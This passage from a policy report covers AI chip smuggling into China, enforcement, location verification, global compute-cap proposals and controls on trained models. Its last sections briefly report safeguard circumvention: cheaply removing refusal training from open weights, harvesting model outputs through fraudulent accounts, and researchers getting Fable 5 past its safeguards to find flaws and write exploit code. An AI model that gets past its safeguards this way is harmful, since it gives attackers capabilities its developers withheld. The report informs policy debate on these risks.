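| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 | 17,000–772,000 | 103,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 191,000–1.0 million | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 211,000–1.1 million | 663,000 |

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. The first estimate started from indictments and news reports about chips leaving legal channels, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling.

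The size of that increase is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected between 10% and 80% of the smuggling, with a middle value of 25%. If the known cases delivered 200,000 H100-equivalents, the true total would be 250,000 at the highest detection rate and two million at the lowest. The middle value is based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured detection rates for chips.

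Two of the known cases account for about 90% of the computing power in the allegations. One is a prosecution of people linked to the server maker Supermicro. The other is a set of news reports about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres appear to hold about 50,000 fewer chips than it imported. The missing chips may not have gone to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

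The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sold. Journalists had found dozens of sellers, but their sales varied widely. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the extremes gives a range of about 8,000 to 1.8 million chips. The two methods produced similar central estimates (530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents), but ranges this wide would overlap even if one method were badly wrong.

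Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz treats the $3.2 billion gap as possible smuggling. At the price of the Supermicro servers, that amount would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. A gap this large makes the lowest smuggling estimates harder to believe, although countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

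Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips smuggled into China provide about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. China also had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's computing power.

Smuggling also seems to have tripled between 2024 and 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI attributes part of the rise to the H20 restrictions, which cut off a legal source and led buyers to turn to the grey market. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of chips during the roughly three months the restrictions lasted.

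### Prosecutions, staff and prices

According to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026), prosecutors charged eleven people in four cases between November 2025 and late November 2026. The cases involved about $974 million worth of chips and servers, and each violation carries up to 20 years in prison. In the largest case, prosecutors allege that three people sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. Many of these allegations have not yet been tested in court.

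The government has also fined companies that broke export rules, including rules on other technologies. The bureau's head, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. That is more than twice what its enforcement unit had to spend in the 2026 budget year:

| Enforcement unit | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
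| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

The overseas staff had already grown from 12 in June 2025, when Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that the bureau wanted 30. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) reports that the whole bureau has $235 million for 2026 and asked for $450 million. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the bureau had no long-term plan for how many staff it needs.

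These are small sums. Even if the enforcement unit spent its whole 2026 budget on AI chips, it would have about $400 for each chip that Epoch AI estimates was smuggled into China in 2025. American governments spent about 250 times the unit's budget on drug enforcement in 2007. Kessler said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", though agency heads usually tell Congress that they need more money.

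More money would not help if officials failed to use it. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former Commerce Department officials allege that the department did not act on evidence of smuggling. Legal exporters also carry a compliance burden, which Powers (2026) warns in *Mind the Gap* could become unmanageable as the department concentrates on enforcement and talks less with industry.

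There is little data on the prices of smuggled chips. Epoch AI suggests that they sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case a dealer resold about $50 million worth of chips for $103 million, and in another, chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million. Most of these mark-ups are smaller than Miron's estimate of two to four times for cocaine. One likely reason is that Chinese law does not forbid selling the chips, so dealers in China need little compensation for the risk of prison.

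Smuggled chips could be cheaper than legal ones for the same computing power. The Supermicro servers cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. Even at double that price, they would have cost less than half as much as the H20s China was importing legally.

Legal sales of H200s could therefore reduce smuggling. A buyer who can get a powerful chip legally with a 25% tariff has little reason to pay a smuggler 50% extra. Becker and colleagues make the same argument for taxing drugs instead of banning them. But the United States would be reducing smuggling by letting China have more of the chips that the controls were meant to withhold.

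### Checking where chips are

Officials learn about diversion mostly from trade records, tips and occasional inspections abroad. Location verification would let them check a chip's location after its sale. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed the idea in an October 2026 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

They compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several electronic ways of locating a chip. They argued that a good method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria.

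Ping-based verification checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes four milliseconds, the signal spent at most two travelling in each direction, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres from the server. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in China. A chip can seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but to seem closer it would have to send the reply faster than light. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argues that this makes the method harder to fool than satellite positioning, although it is much less precise.

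CSET simulated more than ten million scenarios with different assumptions about costs and smuggling. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings, which can be repeated cheaply, while an inspector has to travel to every site. CSET still recommends a few inspections to follow up suspicious results. Existing chips might need only a software update to support pings, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

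A chip's location does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Even a perfect location check would have missed the remote access that the November rule covers. A chip that stops replying to location checks may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken or switched off.

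Ping-based checks also depend on secret keys stored in the chip, which someone with physical access might extract. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead. The method recognised up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests. Feldgoise thinks location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

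The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia and others in the industry object to it. In November 2026, lawmakers were negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be unannounced. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them.

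### Are the controls working?

Supporters of the controls point to how little computing power China has. Legal imports, Chinese production and Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling add up to just under two million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total at more than 15 million, so China's share is at most about an eighth. With the highest smuggling estimate in Epoch AI's range, it would still be below a fifth. Smuggling is therefore large relative to China's computing power but small relative to the rest of the world's.

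These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed such rentals, so Chinese companies may have had access to considerably more computing power than was located in China.

China's chip shortage is also partly its own government's choice. According to a Reuters report summarised in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so those chips would give China almost as much computing power as all the chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in through 2025. The continuing shortage is therefore weak evidence that American controls work, at least for the period since the United States began allowing H200 sales.

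China's ability to replace restricted chips with its own depends mainly on manufacturing. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Some of Huawei's supply may have come from Taiwan, since CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes alleged purchases from TSMC. CSET found that Chinese companies keep gaining market share in several kinds of chipmaking equipment, but lithography remains one of their weakest areas. Nobody has yet found a substitute for ASML's best lithography machines, whereas methamphetamine producers could switch to another ingredient fairly quickly.

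The controls may have encouraged China to develop that equipment, and if it succeeds, the chokepoint will disappear. But Tang and Tran found that China kept up its efforts after the United States allowed H200 sales, which suggests that relaxing the controls now would not stop those efforts.

Chatham House argues that hardware matters less now because developers can improve models through better algorithms. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at a far lower price than American rivals. Chatham House accepts that export controls limit how much computing power Chinese companies have. Better algorithms do not remove that disadvantage, since a company with ten times as many chips can use the same algorithms on all of them.

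The two sides partly judge the controls by different standards. Supporters want the lowest of the four degrees of control, which is to reduce China's total computing power and preserve an American lead. IFP, a think tank, used this standard when it opposed exports of the B30A, another Nvidia chip, warning that they would give Chinese laboratories supercomputers as powerful as American ones at a similar cost. By the supporters' standard, the controls can succeed even if hundreds of thousands of chips are smuggled.

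Chatham House judges the controls by whether China can still develop advanced AI. A single strong Chinese model counts heavily against them by this standard, which is much closer to requiring that they prevent every instance. The officials who enforce the rules aim for less. Feldgoise says that preventing all smuggling would be impossible and that the goal is to break up large smuggling rings.

The smuggling estimates do not show how many chips any single buyer has gathered, which would matter to people who mainly fear one very powerful AI system. According to Tavenner, 450,000 chips would be enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026, but spread among hundreds of buyers, they would be far less useful for a large training run.

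## Proposals to cap computing power worldwide

Export controls keep chips from particular countries but let American companies buy as many as they can afford. People who fear superintelligence want a cap on computing power that applies to American and Chinese companies alike. No government has adopted such a cap, so the evidence comes from comparisons with other goods and from studies of what inspectors could find.

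### What the proposals would limit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would limit the total arithmetic in a training run:

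- Up to 10^22 FLOP (a one followed by 22 zeros), developers could train freely.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine their code and data.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training would be illegal.

Leading companies already exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin for better algorithms.

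The treaty would also require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could still use their chips remotely, as cloud customers do. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could break the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP fairly easily, in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24.

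Other proposals would allow larger training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list the limits in several of them. The "Pause Button" paper, which Koopmanschap co-wrote in 2025, would ban runs above 10^25 FLOP and cap the production of chips. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, both from 2025, put the limit at 10^27 FLOP. The time needed to reach each limit, using the treaty's assumptions about chip speed, would be:

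| Proposal | Ban above | With 16 H100s | With 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 1.2 days |
| Pause Button | 10^25 FLOP | 20 years | 12 days |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 2,000 years | 3.2 years |

Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that appeared in July 2026 and recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander lists its rules for chips in Astral Codex Ten:

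- Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips.
- Data centres would have to be very secure against cyberattacks.
- Chips would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China stop them at any time.
- Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they are running the code they claim to run.

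Plan A would slow the growth of computing power without stopping it. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes a limit of fourfold growth a year. This would allow the United States five billion H100-equivalents in 2032, roughly 300 times the world total in Epoch AI's chip sales data.

The closest U.S. counterpart is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Reason, it would outlaw superintelligence and AI systems with certain "precursor" traits. Banning systems by their traits invites disputes like those Congress faced when it defined assault weapons by their features. A limit on FLOP is more like the ten-round limit on magazines, because inspectors only have to measure a quantity. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's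 abilities before training it.

### The argument from guns and drugs

People who expect a global cap to fail, as drug prohibition did, base their argument on strong demand. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* makes this argument about export controls, and chip smuggling into China shows that demand is strong. But far fewer buyers matter than in the drug trade, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place and the electricity to run them. Some of those buyers would be governments, however, which police cannot arrest.

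Another argument is that worldwide bans fail even when nearly every government supports them. Cocaine is illegal almost everywhere, yet traffickers still supply a huge market. Mindplex and Shooting News Weekly expect a ban on advanced AI to fail for similar reasons. But a few large companies make AI chips, so in this respect the chips are more like Quaaludes than cocaine. The methamphetamine case is less encouraging because the makers of cold medicine resisted controls for two decades, and the AI industry has far more money for lobbying.

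The last premise is that restricting hardware would speed up the search for efficient software, because developers who cannot get chips have reason to look for algorithms that need fewer. DeepSeek is the usual example. Bootleggers responded to Prohibition in a similar way when they switched from beer to whiskey. If this premise is right, a cap would gradually undermine its own enforcement.

But researchers also need chips to test new algorithms, so a cap might slow their work. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Another expects heavy limits on compute to slow that progress enough to gain 15 to 30 years. A third thinks researchers will probably find a way to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, whatever governments do about data centres. These are personal guesses, and they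 disagree on the main question, which is how much a cap would slow algorithmic progress. The comparison with alcohol can't answer it either, because bootleggers already knew how to make whiskey and didn't need new research.

### Alexander's comparison with Xanax

Alexander replies that chip rules would work like the rules for Xanax factories. He distinguishes the harm a regulation does directly from the harm done in enforcing it. A ban on cocaine directly stops people from enjoying the drug, but it also led to unannounced police raids, drug-sniffing dogs at airports and Mexican cartels. He expects Plan A to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year. He expects almost no harm from enforcement, because there are fewer chip factories than Xanax factories and larger companies own them.

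Xanax is still cheap despite the rules on it, at about $14 for a month's supply. Alexander, a psychiatrist, concedes that the rules cause a lot of aggravation, including extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. He thinks Plan A would move the chip industry from about average regulation to the most heavily regulated 5% of American industries. This estimate is loose, since his own first guess was the top 25% and a chip expert he consulted said the top 5%.

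The comparison with gun and drug control is good evidence that governments can license a dangerous product without disrupting most people's lives, but weaker evidence that licensing keeps the product from unauthorized users. The American law that restricts Xanax also covers opioid painkillers, which reached huge numbers of people who were not supposed to have them. Officials can tolerate some misuse of Xanax because one misused pill harms few people. A regulator watching only a few large chip buyers could be much stricter, but it would also have much less room for error if a single hidden project could build a superintelligence.

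### Schneider-Joseph's objection and the dispute over surveillance

David Schneider-Joseph, who advised the American government on chip export controls, rejects the comparison of chips with uranium that supporters of strict controls often make. His essay *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, which predates Plan A, points out, as Brookings does, that uranium has few uses and computing power has many lawful ones. He adds that inspectors can monitor uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity it generates, whereas the danger from AI chips depends on what people run on them. Schneider-Joseph spent months looking for a technical way to identify only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

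His objection is strongest against rules about what people may use AI for. Inspectors under the draft treaty would have the simpler task of determining whether a data centre is running an existing model or training a new one. They could learn a good deal about this from its power use and the traffic between its chips, without reading users' conversations. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite methods that could verify a training run without exposing its contents, but many of these are unfinished. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring features built into chips to take two to five years to develop, and would station inspectors in data centres until then. Developers doing medium-sized training runs would have to let the inspectors see all their data.

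Alexander thinks critics who call Plan A a surveillance state ignore how much surveillance already exists. He says the Trump administration introduced rules in January 2026 requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities and physical security, and that almost nobody noticed. Banks track even small purchases, and OpenAI staff have debated whether to report a user's conversations to the police. But Plan A would stop companies from storing people's conversations with consumer AI.

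Schneider-Joseph is more worried about whoever controls the chips than about what inspectors might read. A government able to switch off the world's AI could use that power to stay in office permanently, and he thinks this danger is probably greater than the one the controls are meant to prevent. He still supports some export controls and identity checks. Plan A would address the danger of permanent rule by spreading computing power, so that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much as the leader. Alexander himself doubts this would work, because a government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and drop the rest.

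### How small a data centre can inspectors find?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job of enforcing a cap into three problems:

- Preventing escape, which means stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules.
- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition, which means making sure that all new chips go to monitored facilities.
- Detecting hidden capacity, which means finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

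They think governments could already prevent escape. Inspectors can watch a facility with cameras, measure its power use and rerun some of its work to check what it did. If they are still unsure, they can have the power cut off. Uncontrolled acquisition also looks preventable, because so few factories make the chips. Governments could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored facility, and halt production wherever they could not. Both tasks become more expensive, but not impossible, as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips.

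Smaller facilities are easier to hide because they are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the facilities that house only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A hidden facility could therefore hold roughly a million chips at most. It would almost certainly hold far fewer, because a million H100s in one place would use about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces.

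The number of places that inspectors would have to consider grows quickly as facilities shrink:

| Facility size | Power use | Known data centres at least this large | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 megawatts | 335–1,325 | Unusually large cooling equipment for the building |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 megawatt | about 1,325–30,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
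| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 megawatts | 10,000–30,000 | Fits in a 12-metre container |

The top and bottom counts come from a 2023 study, and Koopmanschap and Barten inferred the middle range from them. Companies have built many data centres since then. The counts also leave out other businesses that use similar amounts of power. The United States alone has millions of such businesses at the smallest size.

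Satellites can search a country without its permission. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the enforcement breaking point at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided nobody deliberately hides the facility. They cannot rule out that a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, though they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

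They acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 depends on a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller facilities, but the analysis leaves out legal and political obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's work, and what they would do about a violation. The breaking point may also rise over time. Satellites detect cooling equipment, and the amount of it depends on power use, so if new chips do twice as much arithmetic per watt, a 10-megawatt facility will hold 20,000 H100-equivalents.

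Existing proposals pay less attention to hidden facilities than to monitored ones. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves count no measures in the Pause Button paper for finding hidden facilities.

### Why the treaty tracks chips

The treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is 1/625 of the estimated breaking point. Satellites would probably miss a facility with 1,000 H100s, which could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. Governments therefore couldn't enforce the treaty just by looking for suspicious buildings.

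Scher and colleagues expect governments to find clusters of 10,000 chips easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search could become quite difficult below 100. To find small clusters, they rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, whistleblowers and payments to owners who hand over their chips. Under their timetable, governments would monitor every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by the tenth day and above 100 by the hundredth. Monitoring clusters just above 16 would take until the second year, and nobody would ever register single chips.

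Governments would start with better records than Australia had for its banned guns. The companies that make AI chips know who first bought them, although they lose track of chips that are resold or smuggled. Unlike guns, chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years. If governments controlled new production, they would need only one thorough search for hidden chips, and the ones they missed would matter less each year unless algorithms improved.

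That first search would still have to be very thorough. Scher and colleagues warn that existing chips might be enough to train a dangerous AI, even if they soon became a small share of the total. Each government would also have to convince its rival that it had searched honestly, which Australian police never had to do when they looked for rifles. To address this, the treaty would let the United States and China each gather its own intelligence and request inspections at short notice.

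### Falling compute needs

Suppose that a dangerous AI needs a facility with 100,000 chips today, and that better algorithms cut the compute it needs threefold every year. After about two years it would need only 10,000 chips, which is the estimated breaking point. The outcome depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10,000 chips are enough | Years until 1,000 | Years until 16 |
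|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Threefold | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| About 10% | 21 | 42 | 80 |

The threefold rate, which Scher and colleagues use in their treaty, is a 2024 estimate for language models. It is an average, and progress can come in jumps. The invention of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The current rate may well be higher. Alexander says the price of running AI falls about fortyfold a year, but that partly reflects cheaper chips. The cost of running a model can also fall without any change in the compute needed to train one.

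This is why the treaty would restrict research as well as chips. The AI Futures Project describes a stricter alternative to Plan A, called Plan S, in which research bans and a strong taboo slow AI progress at least tenfold. A tenfold slowdown would reduce a threefold yearly fall to about 10% a year, which would keep dangerous facilities above the breaking point for two decades.

It would also change who is subject to the controls. *Plan A by AI 2040* says a taboo would probably not be enough and predicts that such a slowdown would need "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance". Scher and colleagues are more optimistic because they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers among them. But governments would still be monitoring what people think about and publish, which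 Alexander's comparison with factory inspections does not cover.

Plan A aims to slow algorithmic progress while requiring companies to publish their research. Its supporters argue that companies have less reason to race for better algorithms if they must share them. But a secret project could also use the published research. *Plan A by AI 2040* points out that confidence in the plan's ability to stop such projects depends on uncertain estimates of how much compute they would need.

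### Phones, laptops and gaming computers

Plan A would not restrict consumer devices at first, because their small memory and slow communication make them poorly suited to training AI together. According to Alexander, the largest training run spread across separate locations so far was only about 0.1% of the size of a leading one, and it used AI chips rather than consumer devices. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, too many to gather in secret.

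Governments might restrict consumer hardware if production seemed likely to roughly double from its current level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. They would either limit production through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander says buyers might have to pay a tax but would never need a licence for a laptop.

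The graphics chips in powerful gaming computers are a more immediate gap. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* says that the best consumer graphics chips cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips. It concludes that a large stockpile of consumer chips could produce significant AI capabilities, though not enough to keep up with the leading developers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis.

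Plan A's estimate could also become outdated as compute needs fall. If the compute needed to match a 2026 model falls threefold a year, the required share of the world's devices would drop from 5–10% to roughly 1% after two years. Governments would then have to choose between controlling goods that billions of people own and accepting that anyone with enough of them could train such a model.

### Preventing superintelligence or delaying it

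The draft treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues write that this "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and they expect the halt to last for decades. Over that time, even a small yearly chance of missing a violator adds up. But a secret project with a few hundred chips could break the treaty without coming close to a superintelligence, so governments would have time to find most violators before they became dangerous, at least until the compute needed to build one falls much further.

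Plan A could succeed even if some chips are smuggled, because it only has to keep secret projects behind the open ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, argues that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace, according to the interview summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. One commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* doubts that the plan could delay superintelligence until 2040, because it would allow millions of AI systems as capable as top human experts to keep working for years. The commenter expects those systems to produce superintelligence within a few years.

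A cap that covers only some countries would delay advanced AI much less than a worldwide cap. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Even a short delay could be useful if researchers used it to learn how to make AI safe, just as a brief drug shortage gives doctors a chance to treat more drug users.

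Supporters of Plan A consider the agreement's collapse a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects (*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*). Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that the world would have far more chips by the time the deal collapsed, so the race that followed could be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had made a deal. The danger would be greater if the cap had let companies keep building data centres while restricting what they could do with them. By contrast, drinking changed little at first when the United States repealed Prohibition. To address the risk of collapse, Plan A would let the United States and China destroy each other's computing power if the deal fails, while the draft treaty would allow limits on how many new chips factories make each year.

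## Restricting access to trained models

A cap on computing power limits what developers can train in future, but it doesn't affect models they have already trained. A government worried about those models has to control who can use them, which is very different from controlling drugs or guns because models are easy to copy.

### What a copy costs

Training a recent open-weight model can cost more than $100 million, but each additional copy costs only the storage and bandwidth for a large file. If 10,000 people download a $100 million model, the training cost is $10,000 per copy, and if a million people download it, the cost falls to $100 per copy.

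Police seizures raise the price of cocaine partly because traffickers have to replace what they lose. Someone who loses a copy of a published model can download it again for free. A gun buyback like Australia's wouldn't work for models, since people could hand in the file and keep a duplicate. Files for printable guns can be copied and downloaded again in the same way.

A developer also loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights gives up these options permanently. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training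 easily. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing power. Some models rarely refuse harmful requests even before anyone alters them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

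Running a model costs little, although the largest ones need several AI chips. AISI had models attempt a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Three controls

Governments and developers have three main ways to restrict a trained model:

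- **Screening users.** The developer sells access to the model without publishing it, and checks who its customers are and what they ask for.
- **Delaying or limiting release.** The developer holds a model back for a while, or gives it to selected organisations first. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi, in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.
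- **Forbidding new open-weight models.** The government stops developers from publishing weights at all.

Screening burdens the fewest people, but it is also open to diversion. The House committee says federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce their abilities, without needing to steal the weights. This resembles patients collecting opioid prescriptions from several doctors, except that a developer can share what it collects with everyone by publishing a model trained on it.

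### When a restriction is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, propose a test for deciding whether to restrict an AI capability. Almost any restriction also blocks some legitimate use, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They estimate it by multiplying two ratios:

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

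Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on misuses caught ÷ average effect on legitimate uses caught)

If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the benefit it destroys, leaving aside the cost of running it.

One example is MegaSyn, an AI model that designs molecules that might become medicines. In 2021 two researchers changed it to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Running on a six-year-old laptop, it produced a list of more than 40,000 toxins within a few hours, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons.

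Suppose a company hosts a model like this and receives a million legitimate requests a year, each worth $10, and ten requests from would-be poisoners, who would each do $100,000 of harm on average. Withdrawing the model would prevent $1 million of harm but lose society $10 million of benefits, so the value ratio is 0.1. Withdrawal would stop all misuse and all legitimate use, so the targetedness ratio is 1 and the product of the two ratios is 0.1.

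A filter does much better. If it blocks 90% of the misuses and 1% of the legitimate requests, the targetedness ratio is 90 and the product is 9. The filter prevents $900,000 of harm and costs $100,000 in lost benefits. Anderljung and Hazell suggest a filter of this kind, which would withhold any compound above a certain toxicity. Researchers working on antidotes could apply for an exemption, and the company would keep a log for the police.

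Substitution can undermine this result. If nine out of ten blocked poisoners got the same answer from another model, the filter would prevent only $90,000 of harm and the product would fall to 0.9. This could happen, because MegaSyn's creators built it from public data and software. Anderljung and Hazell argue that reducing the number of people who can cause harm is still desirable, even if some train their own models.

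The estimate of harm matters even more. If each poisoner would do $100 million of harm, withdrawing the model entirely would prevent harm worth 100 times the lost benefits, and ten times even if nine in ten poisoners found a substitute. Nobody has good data on the average harm of attacks that have never happened, so two people can apply the same test and reach opposite conclusions.

Anderljung and Hazell don't think restricting capabilities should be the usual response to misuse. A developer often can't tell whether someone asking how to break into a network is a criminal or a security consultant, whereas the police can judge what the person did. Anderljung and Hazell favour restriction when measures taken after the misuse wouldn't be enough, the harm is large, and the restriction can be precise. Chemical weapons meet the first two conditions, since an attacker has countless possible targets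 and punishment comes too late for the victims. AI-written phishing emails are a harder case, because a fraudulent message can look much like an ordinary marketing email.

### Verified access and the suspension of Fable

A company can reduce false alarms by learning more about its customers. Anderljung and Hazell suggest checking customers' identities as banks do, screening them against lists of known scammers and possible terrorists, and monitoring each user's requests over time. A single odd question is weak evidence of misuse, but someone who keeps producing suspicious material is more likely to be misusing the model.

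On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model at two levels of access. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Three days later, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for the company. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic said Fable 5 had been available to hundreds of millions of people.

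Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. If so, the suspension barely hindered attackers while it lasted. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but outsiders could check the claim.

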